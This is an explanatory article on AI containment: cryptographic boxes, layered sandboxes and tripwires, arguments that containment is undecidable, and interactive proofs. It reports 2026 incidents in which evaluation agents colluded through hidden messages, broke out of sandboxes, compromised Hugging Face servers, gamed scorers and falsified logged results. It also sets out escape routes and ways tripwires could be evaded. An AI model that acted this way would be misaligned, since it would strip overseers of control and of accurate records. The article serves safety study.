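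HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from the ones used for homomorphic encryption, so this attack does not break Christiano's box. But it shows that an AI well short of superintelligence can find a weakness that specialists had missed. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the attack very different in quality from the other result Anthropic published with it, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Green argues that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing its new encryption standards (quoted in Willison 2026). The schemes that survive such attacks would deserve more confidence. He makes an exception for the possibility that AIs undermine "all of our hard problems".

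Some cryptography needs no hardness assumption. One example is the one-time pad, but it only hides messages and does not allow general computation on them. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, proposes a box that would be secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The schemes it relies on work only on quantum computers, and the post is a plan rather than a finished design. If somebody built such a box without error, its secrecy would hold however intelligent the AI was, because there would be no hardness assumption for the AI to disprove.

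### The cost of encryption

Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* put homomorphic encryption among the "expensive strategies". That description is still accurate, although the technique has become much faster since 2016. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a language model with eight billion weights on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. On one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor, an earlier system called THOR took 1,651.9 seconds. Their system was 4.51 times faster, which works out at about six minutes.

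Without encryption, processing that input takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 can perform in roughly a hundredth of a second. Encryption therefore makes this task tens of thousands of times slower. The model is small by current standards. Fan and colleagues encrypted the user's input to protect it from the server, but Christiano's box would also encrypt the AI's program, which requires multiplications that take more computation.

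Much of the extra computing and memory that encryption requires comes from the size of the encrypted numbers. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs up to 32,768 numbers into one encrypted block. With its settings, a full-size block takes up about 29 megabytes, while the same numbers would take up 64 kilobytes in an ordinary 16-bit format. Encrypted arithmetic is also limited to operations such as addition and multiplication, so designers must replace many of a neural network's other functions with approximations. More accurate approximations require more multiplications, which add noise.

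Using more processors does not always make encrypted computation faster. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four in every test on one workstation, because the connections between them could not carry the encrypted data fast enough. The new system measures how long computation and data transfer take on the machine it will use, then divides the work accordingly.

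The LessWrong post *FHE can't save us*, also published as *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption increases the computing resources needed by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. It argues that special processors are unlikely to solve this problem, because the main cause is the larger number of operations rather than the inefficiency of ordinary processors. Such processors could still reduce the resources each operation needs.

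This overhead matters most for training. If a company trains a model for three months, a thousandfold slowdown on the same equipment would extend the work to 250 years. Encrypting only the finished model would avoid this delay, but the AI would run unencrypted during training, when it might already be dangerous. *FHE can't save us* adds that companies have strong economic reasons not to pay for encryption, and that anyone who built such a box would hold a dangerous amount of power. A cryptographic box is more practical for a short computation with a valuable answer that a simple program can check, if the operators can wait for it.

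## The layered software container of 2016

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy doubted that developers competing to build an AGI would accept measures as burdensome as encrypted computation or limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, they asked whether lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They designed their container for testing an AGI of unknown abilities, rather than for questioning an Oracle that its operators already assume is superintelligent.

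### A program that plays Super Mario

"The AGI Containment Problem" expects the first AGI to appear in an experiment. It might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and the experiment would then run without the precautions that a human-level system requires. The paper's example is an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers.

The AGI begins by learning to run and jump. To get the best score, it has to explore everything the game allows, including effects that people would call bugs but that are as much a part of the AGI's world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used bugs in a Super Mario game to skip levels, jump to the victory screen and run their own code on the console. An AGI that could run its own code could set the score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

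The AGI might be satisfied with that. But some test software copies the score into a larger number format before passing it to the AGI, so a much higher score may be possible outside the simulated console. The AGI would then have a reason to look for flaws in the software that imitates the console, and it could use those flaws to run code on the server underneath. There it might discover the internet, humanity, and other copies of the game with low scores.

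Nobody in this story gave the AGI a harmful goal. The last step also assumes that the AGI cares about Mario scores in general. If it cared only about its own score, it would have no reason to interfere with other people's games, though it might still resist anyone who tried to reset its own game.

Researchers would want to test for such behaviour, but an AGI might behave well in order to pass, and it might also try to take control of the test environment. The paper concludes that testing whether the tests are safe may itself be unsafe. For example, the direct way to learn how well a program finds security flaws is to let it look for some.

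A container avoids this circularity only if it is secure whatever the test results. The paper therefore requires it to confine even an AGI "significantly more intelligent than anticipated".

### Six requirements

A container here is a set of additions or changes to the software on which the AGI runs. The design is based on the idea of a pure, deterministic function, whose result depends only on its inputs and which has no other effect. A function that adds two numbers always returns 5 for 2 and 3, and it doesn't write to the disk or send an email. If an AGI were a long series of such functions, researchers would know everything that went in and came out. The container is meant to prevent departures from this model, and the paper lists six things it should do.

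The container should block unintended channels for input and output. The internet is the obvious one, but an AGI might also read the remains of deleted files on a disk, or leave information for an AGI in a later test to find.

The container should protect logs and debugging information from tampering by the AGI, so that a programmer who stops the AGI and inspects its state sees the calculation that took place. Similarly, an aircraft's flight recorder takes its readings from the instruments rather than from the pilot's account.

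It should make checks reliable, including the tripwires that shut the AGI down when it does something it was not designed to do.

The container should make every run reproducible. If an AGI behaves alarmingly once in a thousand runs, researchers need to be able to repeat that run exactly, with more monitoring. All randomness should therefore come from a recorded seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. Otherwise, an AGI could get unrecorded randomness from differences in timing, such as which of two processes finishes first.

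The container should allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to its original state after a test. Wiping the disk is not enough if the AGI could rewrite firmware. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list malware that survived a restart in a graphics processor, as well as malware that survived in USB devices and hard disk controllers.

Finally, it should isolate tests from one another, so that experiments running at the same time or on the same hardware cannot exchange information.

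The slides add a more basic requirement, that the machine run only the code the developers want, in the places they want. Several of these requirements protect the researchers' evidence rather than the outside world, so the authors did not think an air gap was enough. No software available in 2016 met all six, but the authors believed that developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing techniques with a few new components.

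### Tripwires

Bostrom had suggested tripwires in his book *Superintelligence*. An AGI in full control of its hardware could remove them, so a container has to keep them out of the AGI's reach. It should also keep the AGI from studying them in detail, even if the AGI can examine the rest of its program.

A technical tripwire detects signs that do not depend on what the AGI is thinking, such as corrupted data, code running in the wrong place, or evidence that the AGI has modified itself. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the AGI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues did not think anyone could design semantic tripwires yet, because such tripwires would depend on algorithms that nobody had invented. They advised researchers to work on technical tripwires and on ways to hide tripwires from an AGI that can read its own memory.

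A tripwire also depends on developers responding to its alarms, and they might ignore it or switch it off if it seems to give false ones. The same guidelines suggest that an alarm might have to withhold details of what happened, presumably because a persuasive AGI could set it off on purpose to get a message read.

Tripwires are most useful against an AGI that needs several attempts. Suppose each attempt to break a layer has a 1% chance of success and the AGI can keep trying. After 500 independent attempts, it has succeeded with a probability above 99%. Now suppose a tripwire catches each failed attempt with probability *d*, and the operators then shut the AGI down for good. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the AGI's chance of getting through before anyone stops it is

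s / (s + d(1 − s)).

With *s* = 1% and *d* = 20%, the AGI's chance of escaping is about 5%, so even a rather poor tripwire can make a near-certain escape unlikely. But if the AGI succeeds on 90% of its attempts, the same tripwire leaves it a 98% chance of escaping, because there are few failed attempts to detect.

### Four layers

The 2016 proposal was to surround the AGI with several kinds of restriction, so that a flaw in one would not release it. The innermost restriction is the programming language. A program that contains no instructions for using the network should be unable to use it, however clever the program is.

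In practice there are loopholes. Much software is written in languages such as C++, in which common mistakes can corrupt the computer's memory and let an attacker run new instructions. An AGI might even do this to itself if one of its modules passed another a number that the second could not handle. Languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent many of these mistakes, but programs written in them usually rely on older, less safe libraries. Hardware can also fail through an effect called RowHammer, in which repeated use of some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. Researchers had produced this effect using JavaScript, the language used in web pages.

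An operating-system sandbox surrounds the program. On Linux, a tool called seccomp lets a program give up most of its rights before any risky code runs. In seccomp's basic mode, the program can keep using files it has already opened but can't open any more, and the operating system enforces this from then on.

The next layer, a virtual machine, contains a complete operating system. If the AGI takes over that inner system, it can still access only simulated hardware, not the real firmware. The critical flaws that Babcock and colleagues found listed in a public database affected both this layer and the sandbox.

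Graphics processors, which do most of the calculation for neural networks, weaken this layer. They share memory with the host computer but lack the protections that ordinary processors have. Their drivers, the programs that control them, are also very large. The slides quote a former Nvidia developer who put one part of a driver at one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. A virtual machine that gives an AGI direct access to a graphics processor exposes all that code to attack.

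The outermost layer is the network, where routers limit which machines can exchange messages with the AGI.

The order of the layers matters because an attacker can usually examine an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. The proposal called for intrusion detection in the outer layers, to catch a breach of the inner ones before the AGI had time to build on it.

An AGI's output can bypass this order. If an AGI produces an image that exploits a flaw in the viewing software, the image can run code on the researcher's own computer, beyond several of the layers. Plain text can also be unsafe. Hidden codes in the text can change colours or move the cursor in a text window, and the slides list past flaws that could let such codes do much more. The slides describe these routes as more critical to defend than the others, because each one leaves fewer layers of protection.

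Babcock and colleagues later added instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates the processor one instruction at a time. It is very slow, and analysts use it mainly to study malicious software. They recommended combining different kinds of techniques, since similar ones tend to have similar limits. They also identified a practical problem that the 2016 paper had hardly discussed. An AGI would probably run on many connected computers, each of which would have to run both an untrusted AGI process and a privileged program to restrict it, and the designers of existing sandboxes had not planned for that.

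### Light, medium and heavy containment

The cost of a safeguard determines who will use it. The 2016 paper sorted safeguards into three classes by cost, and the guidelines of 2017 supplied most of these examples:

| Class | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeably slower or less convenient work | Specialised hardware, instruction-level emulation, an outside team that supervises in real time and holds drills |
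| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes/no answers, homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

The 2016 paper held that research at the time did not need, and was unlikely to adopt, anything beyond light containment. Light containment would protect groups that had no AGI yet and needed only to stop one from escaping before they noticed they had built it. It would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. Developers who knew they were close to human level might accept medium containment, but in a race, anyone who used heavy containment would fall behind.

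The guidelines define heavy containment partly by its cost, but they also require developers to have strong theoretical reasons to think that even a superintelligence could not get round it. The light and medium classes have no such requirement. Most of the layered container consists of sandboxes, virtual machines and firewalls, which are all in the light class. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to suffice against a superintelligence.

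They also feared that researchers would disable parts of an annoying container, just as they might bridge an air gap. They therefore wanted container developers to work with AI researchers and test their products with common machine-learning tools. They reasoned that a slightly weaker container that people leave on may protect more than a strong one that they bypass.

The guidelines added a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and be able to do. The model uses Bostrom's list of abilities in which an AI might surpass people, and matches them to escape routes. An AGI skilled at hacking and planning might use software flaws. One skilled at inventing technology might also find unexpected physical channels, and one skilled at social manipulation might target the staff. Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to estimate upper and lower limits on how well an AGI of a given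 intelligence could find each type of flaw. Without such limits, developers cannot tell which class of containment they need.

Another addition is to limit what the AGI may learn, since manuals for its own hardware, books on psychology and salesmanship, and personal details about the researchers could all help it escape. Security engineers distrust secrecy about a system's design because attackers can buy a copy of an ordinary product and study it. The guidelines argue that secrecy is more defensible for a container because the researchers control everything the AGI reads. They concede that an AGI able to experiment might work out its surroundings anyway, and that experts disagree about how much data it would need. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued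 that knowledge requires extensive, gradual observation.

Hiding information also conflicts with efforts to build an AGI that learns what people value and acts on those values. Such an AGI needs information about what people want, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues expected this to weaken secrecy as a defence against manipulation and said the problem would need stronger measures of other kinds.

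### Multiplying the layers

Using several overlapping safeguards is called defence in depth. It is appealing because layers that are not very good individually can seem excellent together. If an AGI has a 10% chance of breaking each of the four layers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of breaking all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The result is much worse if the AGI is better at finding flaws. If it has a 90% chance of breaking each layer, it breaks all four about 66% of the time. Extra layers help slowly. With ten layers the chance is still 35%, and it takes 88 layers to get back to one in 10,000.

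Adding layers does not protect against a flaw that defeats all of them at once, such as a fault in the hardware they share or a service they all let the AGI use. If the AGI has a 5% chance of finding such a flaw, its chance of escape is at least 5%, however many layers there are.

| Chance of breaking each layer | Four independent layers | Ten independent layers | Four layers with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
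|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 34.9% | 67.3% |

Developers who don't know how intelligent their AGI is have a further problem, even without a shared flaw. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it is about as able as they expect, which gives it a 10% chance against each layer, and a 10% chance that it is far more able, which gives it a 90% chance. On average, then, each layer has an 18% chance of failing. Multiplying the averages gives 0.18⁴, or about one in 950. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

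0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066.

The real risk is 6.6%, more than sixty times what the developers would get by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. Almost all of it comes from the case where they have underestimated the AGI. Different kinds of layer may have unrelated bugs, but they all face the same AGI. If it breaks one layer, that is evidence that it is very capable, so the others are likely to fail too.

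*The AGI Containment Problem* requires the container to hold even against a superintelligence. It proposes exercises in which a security researcher takes the place of the AGI and tries to get out. Such an exercise might justify a figure of 10% for a human attacker, but not a figure for an attacker far more able than any person. The paper's conclusion is more modest than its requirement, and refers to reliable testing of AGIs that approach human-level understanding of the world. Layers can support that claim, because a clever but limited attacker may well break two of them and fail on the third. Against a superintelligence, the container depends on a limit to the attacker's skill at finding flaws.

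### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real computer systems. OpenAI's case involved a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to use a software flaw to retrieve a secret text, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the intended isolation. Each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. When an agent (a model that carries out a task by using a computer) needed a software package, it used an internal company service that could fetch packages from the internet, so the agents were not supposed to need their own connection. The container, the virtual machine around it and the network limits correspond closely to three of the four layers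 proposed in 2016.

The isolation failed in stages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service. According to OpenAI, they could do this without exploiting a flaw because the company had given them all the same credentials. By the end of the month, they had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, and in late June they gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

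After the service broke down in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests. Within about a day, agents were exchanging messages again, and some had reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. One agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls then blocked it, much as they were meant to in the 2016 design, but it got past them through the package service. Between July 11 and 13, agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

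Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

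The agents' motive resembled the one in the Mario story. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They quickly found a way to produce the flags by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

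The messages mattered so much because they let agents combine what they found. Suppose there are 1,200 agents, each with a 1% chance of finding a way through any given layer, and four layers. If the agents cannot communicate, one of them must get through all four layers alone, and the chance that any of them does so is about one in 83,000. If they can share what they find, an escape is almost certain, because different agents can find the way through different layers. These figures are invented and assume that each attempt succeeds independently, but they show that test isolation, which seems the least dramatic of the six requirements, can determine whether the layers work.

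The secure reset was also incomplete, because restoring the hardware does not remove what a model has learned. Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' messages, but the research model had been in training while earlier messages were available, and its agents soon found a new way to communicate.

Accounts of the logs differ. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified the recorded results of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All these cases were small and obvious tests, and the researchers saw no successful attempt to rewrite earlier records, though they could not rule one out. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, the agents attempted what the 2016 paper had warned about, although their target was almost always the automatic scorer rather than a human reader.

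Discovered flaws were the main cause of the escape, but OpenAI's own choices made them more damaging. Many isolated runs depended on one service with shared credentials, the kind of shared weakness that sets a minimum level of risk. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, a form of semantic tripwire that seemed out of reach in 2017, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

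OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also built network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised service no longer gives access to the internet. OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, much as the 2016 paper did.

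### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21, led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A partner company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic intended it to have no internet access and told the models there was none, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open.

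The models did not have to break out of anything. In the calculation above, the chance of getting past the network layer was 100% instead of 10%, and nobody knew. The models used only basic methods against the three organisations, whereas OpenAI's agents had found new flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic, judging its own incident, considers it closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals.

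The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be about to attack the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had compromised one company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

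Chalmers thought an AI would be easier to control if it believed its simulated world was real, as did Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. In this case the models believed their real environment was simulated, which removed a reason for restraint. A developer who tells an AI that nothing around it is real therefore relies more heavily on the containment being secure.

Anthropic lists several checks that might have prevented the incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened. Monitoring on this scale has the false-alarm problem that Babcock and colleagues foresaw. If a tripwire caught all six of these runs but also wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, it would raise about 147 alarms, 141 of them false. Someone would have to take every alarm seriously enough to stop the test.

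## The argument that containment is undecidable

A tripwire reacts only after an AI has begun to do something wrong. A program that could determine beforehand whether an AI would cause harm would be safer. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) that nobody can write such a program if it always has to be right. Their argument comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can solve with unlimited time and memory.

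### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary computer with an endless tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one square. A fixed table of rules then determines what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape, and which internal state it enters next. A Turing machine is very slow, but it can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it, much as a laptop can run any program installed on it.

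Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. Suppose a program checks each even number in turn, starting from 4, and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have never found such a number, or a proof that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program will stop. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop.

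Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will halt. Suppose somebody claims to have written a halting tester. A critic can write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "runs forever". The tester is wrong in both cases. Computer scientists call a yes/no problem undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

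### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. This strategy needs a harm test, a program that takes any other program and its input and correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless". They prove in five steps that no harm test can exist:

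1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. T only writes on its own tape, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something that harms people.
3. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Run the harm test on HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
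5. The harm test would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

If T is the program that checks even numbers, for example, the harm test would have to settle an old question about primes to determine whether HaltHarm was safe.

To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can imitate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language contains at least one explicit operation that harms people.

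Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" in an unusual sense. Lampson and Yampolskiy wanted to restrict what a program could pass to the outside, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues want a perfect decision about when to let a program act. In the 2021 version, they start by imagining a box that holds a superintelligence perfectly, then ask whether experts who tested the AI inside could be certain it was harmless before letting it out. The theorem concerns that decision and does not imply that the box leaks.

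### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. According to the theorem, no program can decide for every possible program whether that program has such a property. They count "displays superintelligence" among these properties.

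Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs. Whether a Turing machine has ten states is a fact about how the machine is built, and anyone can check it by counting them. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good its answers were. If intelligence does depend partly on speed, Rice's theorem does not settle whether a general test for superintelligence is possible.

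Fox makes a similar objection about containment. A program might write a secret into its memory while it works and erase it before giving a harmless answer, and somebody watching the memory could read it. Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable under a definition that rules out such leaks. But the proof with HaltHarm does not need Rice's theorem. If a program can run any computation without leaking and then print a secret, it leaks exactly when the computation halts, so a general test for leaks would also solve the halting problem.

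### Every program and one program

In 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply accepts the original paper's proof but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No general method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet there are proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

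In their 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point with the "busy beaver", the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting among all machines with a given number of states. Small machines can be hard to predict. One five-state machine, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. No single program can identify the busy beavers of every size. They explain that this does not rule out an answer for any particular size, but that the method has to become more complex without limit as the machines get larger.

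CSER also questions the assumption about universal machines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people choose which calculations to do, usually because they expect them to finish and be useful. Designers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that an AI may still be very hard to predict in practice, which it regards as a serious source of risk.

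### Checkers that may refuse

A harm test can err by approving a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem rules out a test that never makes either mistake, but it does not rule out a cautious checker that refuses any program it cannot prove safe.

For example, a checker could run each program in isolation, on the same input it will receive later, and approve it only if it stops within a million steps without using a harmful operation. This checker would refuse the five-state machine, even though that machine is harmless. It would also refuse HaltHarm whenever T needs more than a million steps, without determining whether T ever halts.

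Programmers already use cautious checkers. The forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* cites the programming languages Idris and Coq, whose automatic checks accept only programs that are certain to halt. According to Sofia University's course page *Rice's theorem*, programmers can make such checks possible by attaching information that proves a program correct, or by writing the program in a restricted form that a computer can verify.

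In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to AI. They agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always behaves acceptably, but show that designers can build an unlimited number of acceptable AIs by combining parts and operations already proved safe.

They also describe a filter for any AI that is certain to halt. A separate program, the judge, examines each answer and replaces an unacceptable one with a fixed harmless reply. Only answers that the judge accepts can come out, whatever the AI does. The filter requires extra computation and blocks some useful answers. An ordinary neural network is certain to halt because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers limit the number of steps. If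 they run the model in a loop, as they do with agents, the loop needs a limit too.

The hard part is writing the judge, a program that expresses human values and can tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written it.

Real computers also lack the endless tape in Turing's proof. A machine with *M* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᴹ possible states. After that many steps, it has either halted or returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, but checking every state soon becomes impossible in practice as memory grows. With 100 bits, it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion states a second. Melo and colleagues use the example of one megabit of memory, where the number of states has 301,030 digits.

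Some safeguards work without predicting what a program will do. A concrete wall blocks harmless and harmful programs alike, and a filter that passes only one bit does so regardless of what the program would have done next.

### What caution costs

Alfonseca and colleagues thought program verification worked only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and information about the state of the world, so they concluded that the available methods could not verify it. A cautious checker would have to refuse it, and people would lose the benefits they had built it for, as they would if they isolated it completely. If the checker allowed some answers through, they could still mislead people into doing harm.

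These objections are serious, but they concern what people would give up by being cautious, and the theorem does not prove them. They depend on whether a useful superintelligence can take a form that people can verify. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that people can choose how to design the machine, rather than having to control one that arrives finished from outer space. Fox warns, however, that many modern neural networks are black boxes whose workings people barely understand, and that if more powerful future systems have to be black boxes too, they might as well have come from outer space.

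The 2021 version adds a concession to the 2016 one. Programmers have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so a harm test might have an error rate as small as they like, though never zero. That would help with ordinary software, but an error rate is an average over many programs, and a hostile superintelligence might write a program that the test gets wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

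### Press coverage

The 2021 abstract says that "total containment" is impossible in principle, but the publicity went further. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the researchers, issued a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that calls it "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. IMDEA Networks, another researcher's institute, makes almost the same claim in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. IO+'s headline, *‘Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable’*, has no qualification. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) is closer to the proof because it refers to algorithms.

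In the Max Planck release, co-author Iyad Rahwan explains that operators could not tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This would make a perfect harm test unusable, but operators of a cautious checker could set a deadline and treat a missing answer as a refusal.

CSER worried that readers would think research on verifying AI was pointless. Manuel Alfonseca himself told Yuan (2021), of the technology site Synced, that people might never build even an AGI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise". Later academic work has nevertheless taken up the argument. Haider gives incomputability as one of five reasons why complete control of AI is unattainable, and Yampolskiy also came to argue that AI is uncontrollable.

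### Interactive proofs

Another response is to make the AI prove its safety to people less capable than it is. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, bases this on a method from theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover without trusting it.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two wallets, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the wallets behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover which is which. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If the wallets are identical, even a superintelligence can only guess. Its chance of guessing right *k* times in a row is 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. The verifier can therefore become almost certain that the colours differ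 without seeing the difference herself.

The guarantee holds however intelligent the prover is, provided that the result of each coin toss stays secret and nothing but colour distinguishes the wallets. If one wallet had a scratch, for example, the prover could use it to tell them apart and cheat.

Carlson explains that before applying the method to an AGI, researchers must choose a property to prove, express it mathematically, find a proof method that works with that representation, and choose a suitable random-number generator. The system that controls the AGI's behaviour must also belong to a class for which such proofs are reliable. The proposal does not try to cover every program, so it does not contradict the undecidability theorem.

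Carlson's uses for the method include detecting changes to the part of an AGI that contains its ethical rules. Suppose the original rules never allow a certain action, but an altered copy allows it when 20 yes/no conditions are all true. The two versions differ in only one case out of 1,048,576, so a few hundred random checks would almost certainly miss the change.

If the rules contain no loops and read each condition at most once, the verifier can turn them into formulas and try numbers other than 0 and 1. Here the original formula always gives 0, while the altered one multiplies the 20 inputs together. The verifier chooses each input at random from 0 to 60 and takes the remainder after dividing the product by 61. Because 61 is prime, the remainder is 0 only if at least one input is 0. A single test reveals the change about 72% of the time, and ten tests all miss it about once in 320,000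 attempts.

In Carlson's outline, the AI evaluates the formulas, but a dishonest AI could report matching results, so the verifier should do this fairly simple arithmetic herself. She also needs to know that the AI has submitted the rules it actually uses. Even then, the test shows only that nobody has changed the rules, and the original rules may have been bad.

Carlson assigns a prime number to each rule or step and represents a sequence of steps by the product of their primes, to check whether an action follows from particular rules. In a small example, the step "Is task ethical?" has the number 31, and the path to it is represented by 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. A verifier can divide 558 by 31 to confirm that the path includes the ethical check, but the division does not show whether the check gives the right answer. Carlson accepts that people cannot yet describe ethical rules precisely enough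 in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

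## How the proposals were received and revised

The people who proposed confinement did not expect it to hold a superintelligence for long. Yampolskiy hoped it would give researchers more time, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were discouraged by their survey of control methods. Later writers have mostly debated how confinement could be useful as a temporary measure and what should eventually replace it.

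### Constraints and goals

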